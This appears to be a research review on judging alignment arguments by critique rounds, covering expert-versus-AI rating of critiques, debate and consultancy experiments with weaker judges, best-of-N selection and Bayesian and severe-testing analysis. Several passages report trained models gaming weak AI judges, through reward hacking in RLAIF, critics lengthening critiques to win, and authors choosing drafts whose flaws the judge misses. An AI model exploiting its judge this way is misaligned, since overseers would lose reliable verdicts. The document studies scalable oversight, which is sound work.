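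The product also stays the same if a critic adds a bad objection to a good one. The extra objection attacks more of the position, which can raise centrality, but strength then falls by the same factor. Mistakes elsewhere in the critique lower its correctness and usually its overall rating. A perfect refutation in an unclear, rambling and error-filled critique might get only 0.5 overall. The product is better than the overall rating for a survival score, since a flaw in an argument is just as serious when the critic writes badly.

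Some of the rating rules protect the author. A critique gets a strength of 0 if it merely says that a position doesn't justify its claims, or if it only cites what most philosophers believe. The same usually applies to a point that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account, which the raters call "priced in". For example, if someone recommends a policy for its advantages, the objection that it could also have downsides is priced in when the critic doesn't name any.

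If a position is ambiguous, the raters give the most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest. This stops critics from winning by misreading the author, but it also makes vague arguments harder to refute. Listing an argument's claims before the first critique reduces that problem, because the author has to choose a reading.

The raters normally score a critique as somewhat weaker when the author could escape it with a small, obvious change. They make an exception for proposed methods and experiments. For example, a critique that points out an obvious, easily patched loophole in a proposed alignment technique still gets a high score. This exception fits a critique round in which the judge scores a frozen text and treats any repair as a new version.

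### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Many philosophers think this is impossible, meaning that purely factual statements never imply what anyone should do. The argument is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The author says both premises are descriptive, since one states what a person believes and the other states that her beliefs are true. A critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

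The experts are right, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who believes that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. The "ought" enters in the second premise. If all of her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same three experts gave it scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

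Claude Opus 4 noticed that the first premise describes a belief, but then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. The model probably accepted the critique because it resembles a good objection to many other arguments of this kind. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few examples in the prompt made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

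In a critique round, Claude Opus 4 would have ruled that the argument was refuted. The ruling would have been correct, but for the wrong reason. The author could point out that the first premise only reports a belief. If the judge accepted this reply and no other critic attacked the second premise, which contains the actual flaw, the argument would survive.

### How far experts agree

To find out how much ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, never just because others disagreed. The dataset includes both the original and the revised ratings.

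The researchers measured how far apart two sets of ratings were with a weighted sum, in which each term is the absolute difference between the two raters:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

If the human reference rater gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the distance between raters depends only on their differences in clarity and overall rating, weighted equally. On the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, the distance between Claude Opus 4's ratings and Cooper's is 0.73.

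The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a distance of 0.169. This comparison favours the humans, since their own ratings make up the average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's ratings had a distance of 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's had a distance of 0.208.

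An organiser may be able to get much of this improvement without long meetings. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing other people's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the best AI judges' ratings, but the team felt that these added little. The meetings took about nine minutes of each participant's time per critique.

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critic must give to refute something. Discussion narrowed nearly all of these disagreements to within 0.3. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is direct evidence that people can judge an objection without first agreeing on the underlying question, though it is only one case.

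Three disagreements remained large. One concerned the claim that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison. In another, an author wanted the state to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and a critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters couldn't agree on whether that objection had already been taken into account.

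If a critique succeeds with a strength of 0.5 or above, three of the four raters would accept the critique about legs, and one of the four would accept the critique about housing. Cooper and colleagues found strength hardest to determine between about 0.2 and 0.8, where two raters could differ by almost 0.3 without being able to say why. A cut-off in the middle of the scale therefore turns small differences of taste into opposite verdicts. Organisers could reduce this problem by sending mid-range critiques to a second judge or recording them as undecided.

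### How closely AI judges match the experts

The 2025 paper ranked about 40 models by how well they ordered critiques of the same position. When a model prefers the worse critique in a pair, its loss is the difference between the experts' ratings of the two. If the ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, the loss is only 0.02. GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing, and a few small models did no better than chance. Letting models reason for longer before answering made little difference. The researchers suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to judging critiques.

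Newer models do better. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues built in collaboration with Anthropic, combines three tests on a scale where 0 is random guessing. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent. For example, a model should never rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

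As of 10 August 2026, the highest score was 73.6 (± 2.1), for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. If that model also scored 100 on the other two tests, it would reach about 91 on the index. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect the best models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

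Two fifths of the index comes from two tests of other skills, so it isn't a direct measure of judging. Those tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Claude Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Its LMCA score also can't have been close to the ceiling of 85, because even the best models were still well below that.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also reports LMCA results, drawn from the index's public leaderboard. It describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model can score well by giving higher ratings where the experts do, even if it rates everything too high. Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but if critiques rated 0.5 or higher succeed, the experts would accept one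 and the model all three. An organiser therefore has to check a model's ratings at the cut-off before using it as a judge, even if it does well on the leaderboard.

Results also depend on the prompt. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested models as raters on human-written critiques from LMCA. Some models rated all 747 critiques that had a complete expert rating, and others rated a subset of 324. The prompt Cooper's team used for all seven ratings wasn't public, so the researchers wrote their own. They warn that their error figures can't be compared with the published ones, and they rely only on differences between models given the same prompt.

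AI judges may do better when they can see how an expert rated other critiques of the same argument. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the rating rules and three rated critiques of a position, then asked it to rate a new critique written by an AI. They describe the results as fairly accurate. In a critique round, an expert could rate the first few critiques and leave most of the others to the model.

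### Judges that overrate bad critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether the expert ratings could be used to improve an AI judge. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without any written reasoning. They calculated its rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training then moved these probabilities towards the expert's rating, with some credit for nearby digits. This method required only the experts' numbers, which was useful because the experts had rarely written down reasoning for the model to imitate.

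The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained judge ranked unseen critiques better than the untrained one in all five. It closed about half of the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one of the five test sets, the researchers looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

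| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Untrained judge's mean rating | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge rated 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques excellent, but only 10% of the worthless human-written ones. These percentages represent about 17 and 4 critiques, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The judge was far too generous in general, since even the worthless human-written critiques received a mean rating of 0.62.

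One explanation is that the judge mistook fluent, confident writing for good argument. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also notes that the makers of the LMCA dataset used judge models to filter the AI-written critiques, so the bad ones were included partly because they had fooled an AI judge. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool this particular Qwen model. Still, the table doesn't show how much of the gap between 29% and 10% would remain with unfiltered critiques.

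The researchers also tested the judge on reworded critiques. Even before training, it gave almost the same rating to a critique and its reworded version, so the exact wording can't have mattered much. The judge may still have been influenced by a confident tone, which can survive rewording. The improvement from training carried over to the reworded critiques. With Mandarin translations, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. On one division of the data, training for twelve passes instead of three reduced the ranking error further in both languages. In English, the error there was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve.

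A judge could also avoid ratings of 0.9 by rating every critique lower, including good ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every rating equally would not improve the ranking. But an organiser who trains a judge this way should check how many good critiques it now rejects.

The filtering may be an artefact of LMCA, but many critique rounds would filter more strongly in the same way. If several AI critics attack an argument and only the most damaging critique counts, the scoring rule selects for the critiques that the judge overrates most. Training the critics to convince the judge would strengthen this selection further. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects models trained against such a judge to find ways of exploiting its weaknesses.

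### What judging errors do to a survival score

A judge who accepts a bad critique can count a sound argument as refuted, and every additional critic gives the judge another chance to make this mistake. A judge who rejects a good critique can let a flawed argument survive. More critics may help with this second mistake, because one of them might explain the flaw more clearly, but not if the judge misunderstands the point itself.

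The effect of a single mistake by the judge depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the share of critiques that failed, accepting one bad critique out of 20 lowers a sound argument's score by five percentage points. If one decisive flaw is enough to refute an argument, the same mistake makes the sound argument count as refuted. Replies can correct some of these mistakes if the judge is willing to change a verdict.

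The errors also affect comparisons between arguments. If a judge were equally overgenerous to all critiques, too few arguments would survive, but the better ones might still rank higher. With errors like the one about Aunt Dahlia, however, an argument that merely looks like a well-known fallacy could lose repeatedly to the same bad objection. If the judge also prefers AI-written critiques, an argument attacked by AI critics will look worse than an equally good one attacked by people.

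Researchers can't count these errors directly in conceptual arguments as they can in code or logic, where they can test whether judges check critics' claims. LMCA compares AI judges only with the experts' ratings, so a judge loses points if it finds a flaw that Cooper missed. The estimated ceiling of 85 has the same limitation because it is based on how well the experts agree with each other, and they could all miss the same flaws.

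One person produced most of the ratings, and the people who checked them discussed their disagreements with her. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. This matters especially for alignment arguments, because alignment researchers disagree about which work in their field is good. An organiser could recruit judges from opposing camps, have them rate the same critiques before any discussion, and publish both sets of ratings.

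## Does survival track correctness where the answer is known?

Researchers can have a critic attack a computer program, let a judge decide whether the program is correct, and then run its tests to see whether the judge was right. They have done similar experiments with logic puzzles, mathematics and factual claims. In all of them, an answer survives if the judge still accepts it after reading the critique. The judge rules only on the answer, so a correct answer ought to survive even if the reasoning behind it is bad, whereas a conceptual argument with bad reasoning ought to fail.

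*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early work. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by an AI model helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code, using OpenAI's CriticGPT model. But AI critics also described flaws that weren't there. A critic that reports weaker suspicions will usually catch more real flaws and raise more false alarms. A programmer can tolerate some false alarms, because checking one may take only a few minutes, but they do more harm in a critique round.

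Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether critics improve faster than authors as models get better.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy, in which the judge hears only the side defending the answer. The advantage weakened when the judge could read the text, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the early comparisons favoured debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That makes consultancy easier to beat, since a model free to choose would normally defend the answer it thinks is right.

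### A stronger critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both of these advantages. Their judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the author defends an answer it came up with. The same model that plays the author also plays the critic, which reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and argues for that view. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

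The researchers measured the verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For correct answers, TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of correct answers it rejected. For wrong answers, TP is the number of wrong answers it rejected, and the FP and FN counts swap. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. The judge is right 75% of the time, but F1 is 0.86 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.43. The penalty is sensible because a judge that accepts every answer is useless for scoring.

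| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
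| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The gains are in percentage points of macro-F1, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had read.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working alone, and in the pair of small Qwen models, the critic was better by only 0.7 points. All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not make a critic useful.

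The judges in the successful pairs also checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, and seems to have relied on the critic's word.

Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. The successful pairs also included the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

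When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a survival score from such a judge depends mostly on how good the critic is. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before, which is encouraging for scoring by critique.

But these critics were free to agree with the author. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers when it judged alone. Its acceptance rate for correct answers rose by 33 percentage points after it saw the critic's opening statement. A critic that must always attack, like the ones Arcadia Alignment uses, can't help a judge in this way.

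The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the large Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With a stronger judge and the original instructions, it was 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9, which could be chance. The gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while macro-F1 under debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. An organiser with a capable judge may therefore gain little from a critic of about the same ability.

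### One objection the judge checked and one it didn't

In a summary of the study *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a problem called "Construct a tree". Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, a program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The program in their example rejected the task as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes are children of the root.

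Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem, filled in a table of checks and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum sum and gave a failing case. The judge worked out the minimum for itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program lets this input through, although the sum can't be less than 5. The judge then changed its verdict.

The failure comes from the gpt-oss pair. The author's program used a formula that was right for every *n* ≥ 1 but wrong for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table in which the program handled *n* = 0 as a special case, and confidently rejected the objection. The code contained no such case and would have printed 4 for *n* = 0.

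The critic did its job in both examples. The judge was at fault in the second, as the transcript would show. An organiser who saw only that the program had survived might conclude that the critic had missed the flaw and pay for more critics.

The answer key can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues ran earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and an AI review later flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asks for a series covering a date range, including both ends, which makes ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but its test requires nine. A critic could correctly predict that a sensible program would fail this test, and a judge that accepted the program would be marked wrong. In those earlier debates, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame the faulty tasks for this difference.

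### Authors who submit what the judge likes best

An author with an AI system can generate fifty answers and submit the one most likely to win. To test how this affects correctness, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*N*, in which the author generates *N* answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

The study used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, so that selecting among its solutions could either raise or lower accuracy. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

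With no critic, selection on the programming problems raised the author's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The more solutions the author could choose from, the more often it found a wrong one whose error the judge missed. On the grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Whether selection helps therefore depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed, which an organiser may not know in advance.

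Adding a critic reduced the problem on the programming tasks and the Lean proofs. The author won less often and was right more often. Part of this could be due to the extra text, so the researchers also tested the author with more thinking tokens instead of a critic. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

The researchers then let the critic choose too, keeping whichever of ten critiques lowered the judge's credence most, as in the worst-critique score. This made no clear difference to the author's accuracy. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the study found that averaging the judge's credence over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with replies. This is some evidence that the average is a better guide to correctness than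 the worst-critique score when the judge is unreliable.

On individual questions, a stronger critique helped when the critic could compute a counterexample. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms of length *M* and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step. The program must calculate the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The author's program used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which the author had checked against a single example.

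With two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated the answer as 6, concluded that the formula happened to work there, and left the judge's credence in the program at 0.59. Another critic calculated 4, reported a counterexample, and lowered the judge's credence to 0.

The correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to the first tip and one step back, then needs three more on average to reach the other tip. Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the program does fail on this input, but the critic's figure was also wrong. The judge reached the right verdict but missed this error, which was easy to do when answering in a single word. A similar error in a critique of a correct formula might have led the judge to reject the formula.

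The study has only 28 main questions, and its estimates get noisier as the author and critic select more strongly, so it could have missed a modest benefit from better critics. Results were similar on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet sometimes but not always solved, and when the judge could reason in writing about the programming problems.

Selecting from a fixed pool applies weaker pressure than training a model to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more answers while the share of correct ones declined. When they trained the model as both author and critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared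 with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. This small difference in peaks matters less than the fact that accuracy held up after the peak with the critic, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critics in this experiment also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs their critiques kept getting longer, and they soon won on almost every problem, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues admit that such a limit can also keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, which would matter more for an alignment argument than for an arithmetic problem.

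### How much replies help

In the study of weak judges, a judge given only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases for the three successful pairs. Replies made no measurable difference to macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues conclude that one independent critique can substitute for a whole debate, with less computation, if the aim is to label an answer once.

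Arcadia Alignment got a different result. A reply from the author raised accuracy on the programming problems and the grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where authors also won more often. Authors had instructions never to concede, and the judge had to decide whether a proof would pass a computer check without being able to run it. A confident explanation of why each step works may have been enough to persuade the judge.

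Kenton and colleagues tried replies to the critique with an even weaker judge. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, but adding a reply made up for the judge's weakness.

These results may differ because the critics had different instructions. In the study of weak judges, a critic who thought an answer was correct could say so, which left the author little to correct. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack every solution, so a correct one always faced at least one bad objection, which the author could expose in a reply. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, replies are worth including when critics are not allowed to concede and the judge can check what the author says.

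### Judges who already have an opinion

Alignment researchers often have firm views before they read an argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with 68 judges who held strong views about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific mainstream and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In consultancy, one copy defended a verdict that was wrong about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions.

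| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate beat consultancy by about 10 points overall and by 15 among mainstream judges. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptical judges is not statistically significant. Debate helped sceptical judges about as much as mainstream ones, but its advantage over consultancy was smaller among sceptical judges because consultancy helped them too.

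Much of the difference between the methods comes from judges who started out right and then met a consultant defending the wrong answer. Only 49% of them were still right at the end, which is a good reason not to let an author present an argument unopposed. But as in the earlier studies, the baseline is weak, because the consultant didn't choose which answer to defend.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always giving a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

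A newer experiment found a smaller effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Each person saw only one discussion. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those who read a consultancy. Because the debate group started below 50%, random guessing would also have raised their accuracy, so the final figure, which isn't far above chance, is more informative than the rise.

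Confident judges were right more often. Of all the people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in a group, 61% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, but group discussion did not improve accuracy. An organiser could therefore collect several independent verdicts with confidence ratings before letting judges talk to each other.

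Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. One debater always had to defend the false statement, which added arguments that could mislead a judge who couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. A critic who has to attack a sound argument could mislead such a judge in the same way.

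### When the critic has nothing to run

The accuracy figures from these experiments don't carry over to alignment arguments, because they depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with, how hard the flaws were to find, and which models took part.

The risk from selection probably carries over from programs to arguments about deception. An author who submits whichever of fifty drafts the judge rates highest will benefit from any mistake the judge makes regularly. AI judges of philosophical arguments do make regular mistakes, such as giving worthless critiques high ratings. It is less clear that adding a critic would help as much as it did with programs.

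The most useful critiques in the experiments gave the judge an easier question to answer. For the tree-building program, the judge only had to try *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, without understanding the whole program. Some objections to conceptual arguments also do this. A critic can show that two claims contradict each other, or describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and a judge can often check this quickly.

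When the objection is that training on short tasks might still leave a model with a long-range goal, the judge has no input to try and has to estimate how likely this is for models that don't exist yet. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could break vague questions into smaller claims that a judge can check, but say they have not shown this.

In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, the program was wrong, and the critic argued that its search method could skip the best solution. The critic tried specific inputs, found that the program handled them correctly, and then claimed that some larger case would make it fail. No critique in the pool contained a working counterexample, and choosing the strongest critique made the results on this problem worse. Critics of alignment arguments will often have no case that proves the weakness they describe, even when they are right about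 it, and a judge will then have little besides plausibility to go on.

An organiser can still check one of the two conditions from the study of weak judges by reading the transcripts to see whether the judge examined the critic's claims or only summarised them. To check the other condition, that the critic is better than the judge at recognising flawed arguments, the organiser would need arguments whose flaws are already known. Expert ratings of critiques can only partly substitute for these.

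Elasky and colleagues tried debates on math problems with a single final answer and found that models often reached the right one through steps that made no sense. In one transcript, the critic accepted an unproven claim that the whole solution depended on, but the answer was still correct. A judge who let that solution survive would count as accurate in any of the experiments with known answers. The same leniency would be a mistake with a conceptual argument, because the reader has only the reasoning to rely on.

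## What survival shows, given the critics' strength and effort

Suppose the argument that training on short tasks prevents deception has survived its critique rounds. If critics like these refute nearly every flawed argument, its survival is good evidence. If they usually miss the flaw, it means little. Working out how much to believe the argument takes three probabilities:

- *p* is the probability, before the attack, that the argument is sound, which here means that it has no decisive flaw.
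- *d*, the detection rate, is the probability that the critique rounds refute a flawed argument.
- *f*, the false refutation rate, is the probability that they refute a sound one.

Say an AI system has written 100 arguments, of which 30 are sound, so *p* is 0.3. If *f* is 0.1, 27 of the sound arguments survive. If *d* is 0.5, so do 35 of the 70 flawed ones. That makes 62 survivors, and 27 of them, or 44%, are sound. The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem:

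probability that a survivor is sound = *p*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

With the same *p* and *f*, the result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate *d* | Sound arguments that survive | Flawed arguments that survive | Probability that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 63 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 35 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 7 | 0.79 |

In the top row, *d* equals *f*, so the critics refute flawed arguments as often as sound ones, and survival doesn't change how likely an argument is to be sound. If *d* is lower than *f*, survival makes an argument less likely to be sound. With *d* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.3, only 25% of the survivors are sound. This could happen if the judge accepts bad objections to arguments that resemble a well-known fallacy, as Claude Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and the author submits only drafts whose flaws this judge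 tends to miss.

Survival multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), whatever the odds were before, so people who disagree about *p* can still agree on this factor. If *f* is 0.1, the factor is 1.8 when *d* is 0.5 and 9 when *d* is 0.9. A factor of 9 moves someone who started at 10% to 50%, and someone who started at 50% to 90%.

### Popper and Mayo on surviving tests

Philosophers of science have long argued about what a claim gains by surviving criticism. In the preface to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) wrote that when we propose a solution, we ought to "try as hard as we can to overthrow our solution". He added that criticism is fruitful only if the solution has a definite form, which is also the reason to freeze an argument's text and list its claims.

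Popper would have rejected the formula, though. He uses "corroboration" to mean how well a theory has stood up to tests, and in his chapter on it he calls the whole problem of the probability of hypotheses misconceived. He wants people to judge a hypothesis by assessing "what tests, what trials, it has withstood". On this view, a critique round produces a record of attacks and their results, and nobody should convert that record into a probability.

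Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, adopt Popper's demand for severe tests but object that he lets people conclude too little from them. As they describe his position, a theory that survives "may be true", but its record covers only past performance and doesn't entitle anyone to rely on it. That position is little help to a developer deciding whether to use a training method.

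For Mayo and Spanos, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that fit less well if the claim were false. Their example is a student who gets a high score on a difficult exam. If hardly anyone who hadn't mastered the material could score that high, the score is good evidence that this student has mastered it.

In a critique round, the claim is that the argument has no decisive flaw, and survival is the result that agrees with it. The second condition then requires a high *d*. An argument that survives critics with a *d* of 0.1 has not passed a severe test. Treating its survival as support would be what Mayo and Spanos call a fallacy of acceptance, which is taking a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

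Severity and *d* are equal when the only possible results are survival and refutation, but they differ when the result is a score. Suppose the judge refutes arguments that score below 0.5 after the worst critique, and 70% of flawed arguments do, so *d* is 0.7. If 95% of flawed arguments score below 0.8, an argument that scores 0.8 has passed with a severity of 0.95, because severity depends on the score the argument got. Statisticians call the equivalent of *d* a test's power, which is easy to confuse with severity. Mayo corrected one reviewer who had confused them, as he admits in The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of her book.

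Mayo and Spanos deliberately leave *p* out of severity. They want to measure how well critics have probed a claim, and they assign severity to the test instead of the claim. According to a review of Mayo's later book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she and her followers hold that statistical inference doesn't need degrees of belief, and that a low long-run error rate isn't enough to justify it. Leaving out *p* is attractive for alignment arguments because nobody knows what share of them is sound.

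A Bayesian would reply that *p* still matters even if we leave it out. If an AI system produces arguments in bulk and only 3% are sound, a round with *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1 is still fairly severe, but only 22% of the surviving arguments are sound. A developer who relies on one of them will probably be wrong, however well the critics probed it.

Other criticisms are more technical. According to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, severity does not converge as a sample grows unless the threshold for passing changes with the sample's size. That result is about statistical tests, but it is a reason to be careful about adding critics without changing the pass mark. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, discusses the problems Mayo's approach faces with high-level theories, a case closer to alignment arguments. In a statistical test, "the claim is false" usually means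 that some quantity differs from a stated value, and a model gives the probability of each result in that case. An alignment argument can be flawed in many unrelated ways, and no model gives the rate at which critics would notice each one.

The *d* in the formula is therefore an average over different flaws. Critics might refute 95% of arguments with a gap in the logic but only 30% of those with a false assumption about future AI systems. An argument that survives these critics has passed a severe test for gaps but not for false assumptions. If an organiser can estimate *d* for each type of flaw, those estimates are more useful than the average.

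### What more effort buys

The detection rate rises with critique effort. The simplest way to model this is to assume that critics have the same chance of finding the decisive flaw in every hour they haven't found it yet. If *e* is the effort and λ (lambda) is the rate at which they find such flaws, then

*d*(*e*) = 1 − exp(−λ*e*)

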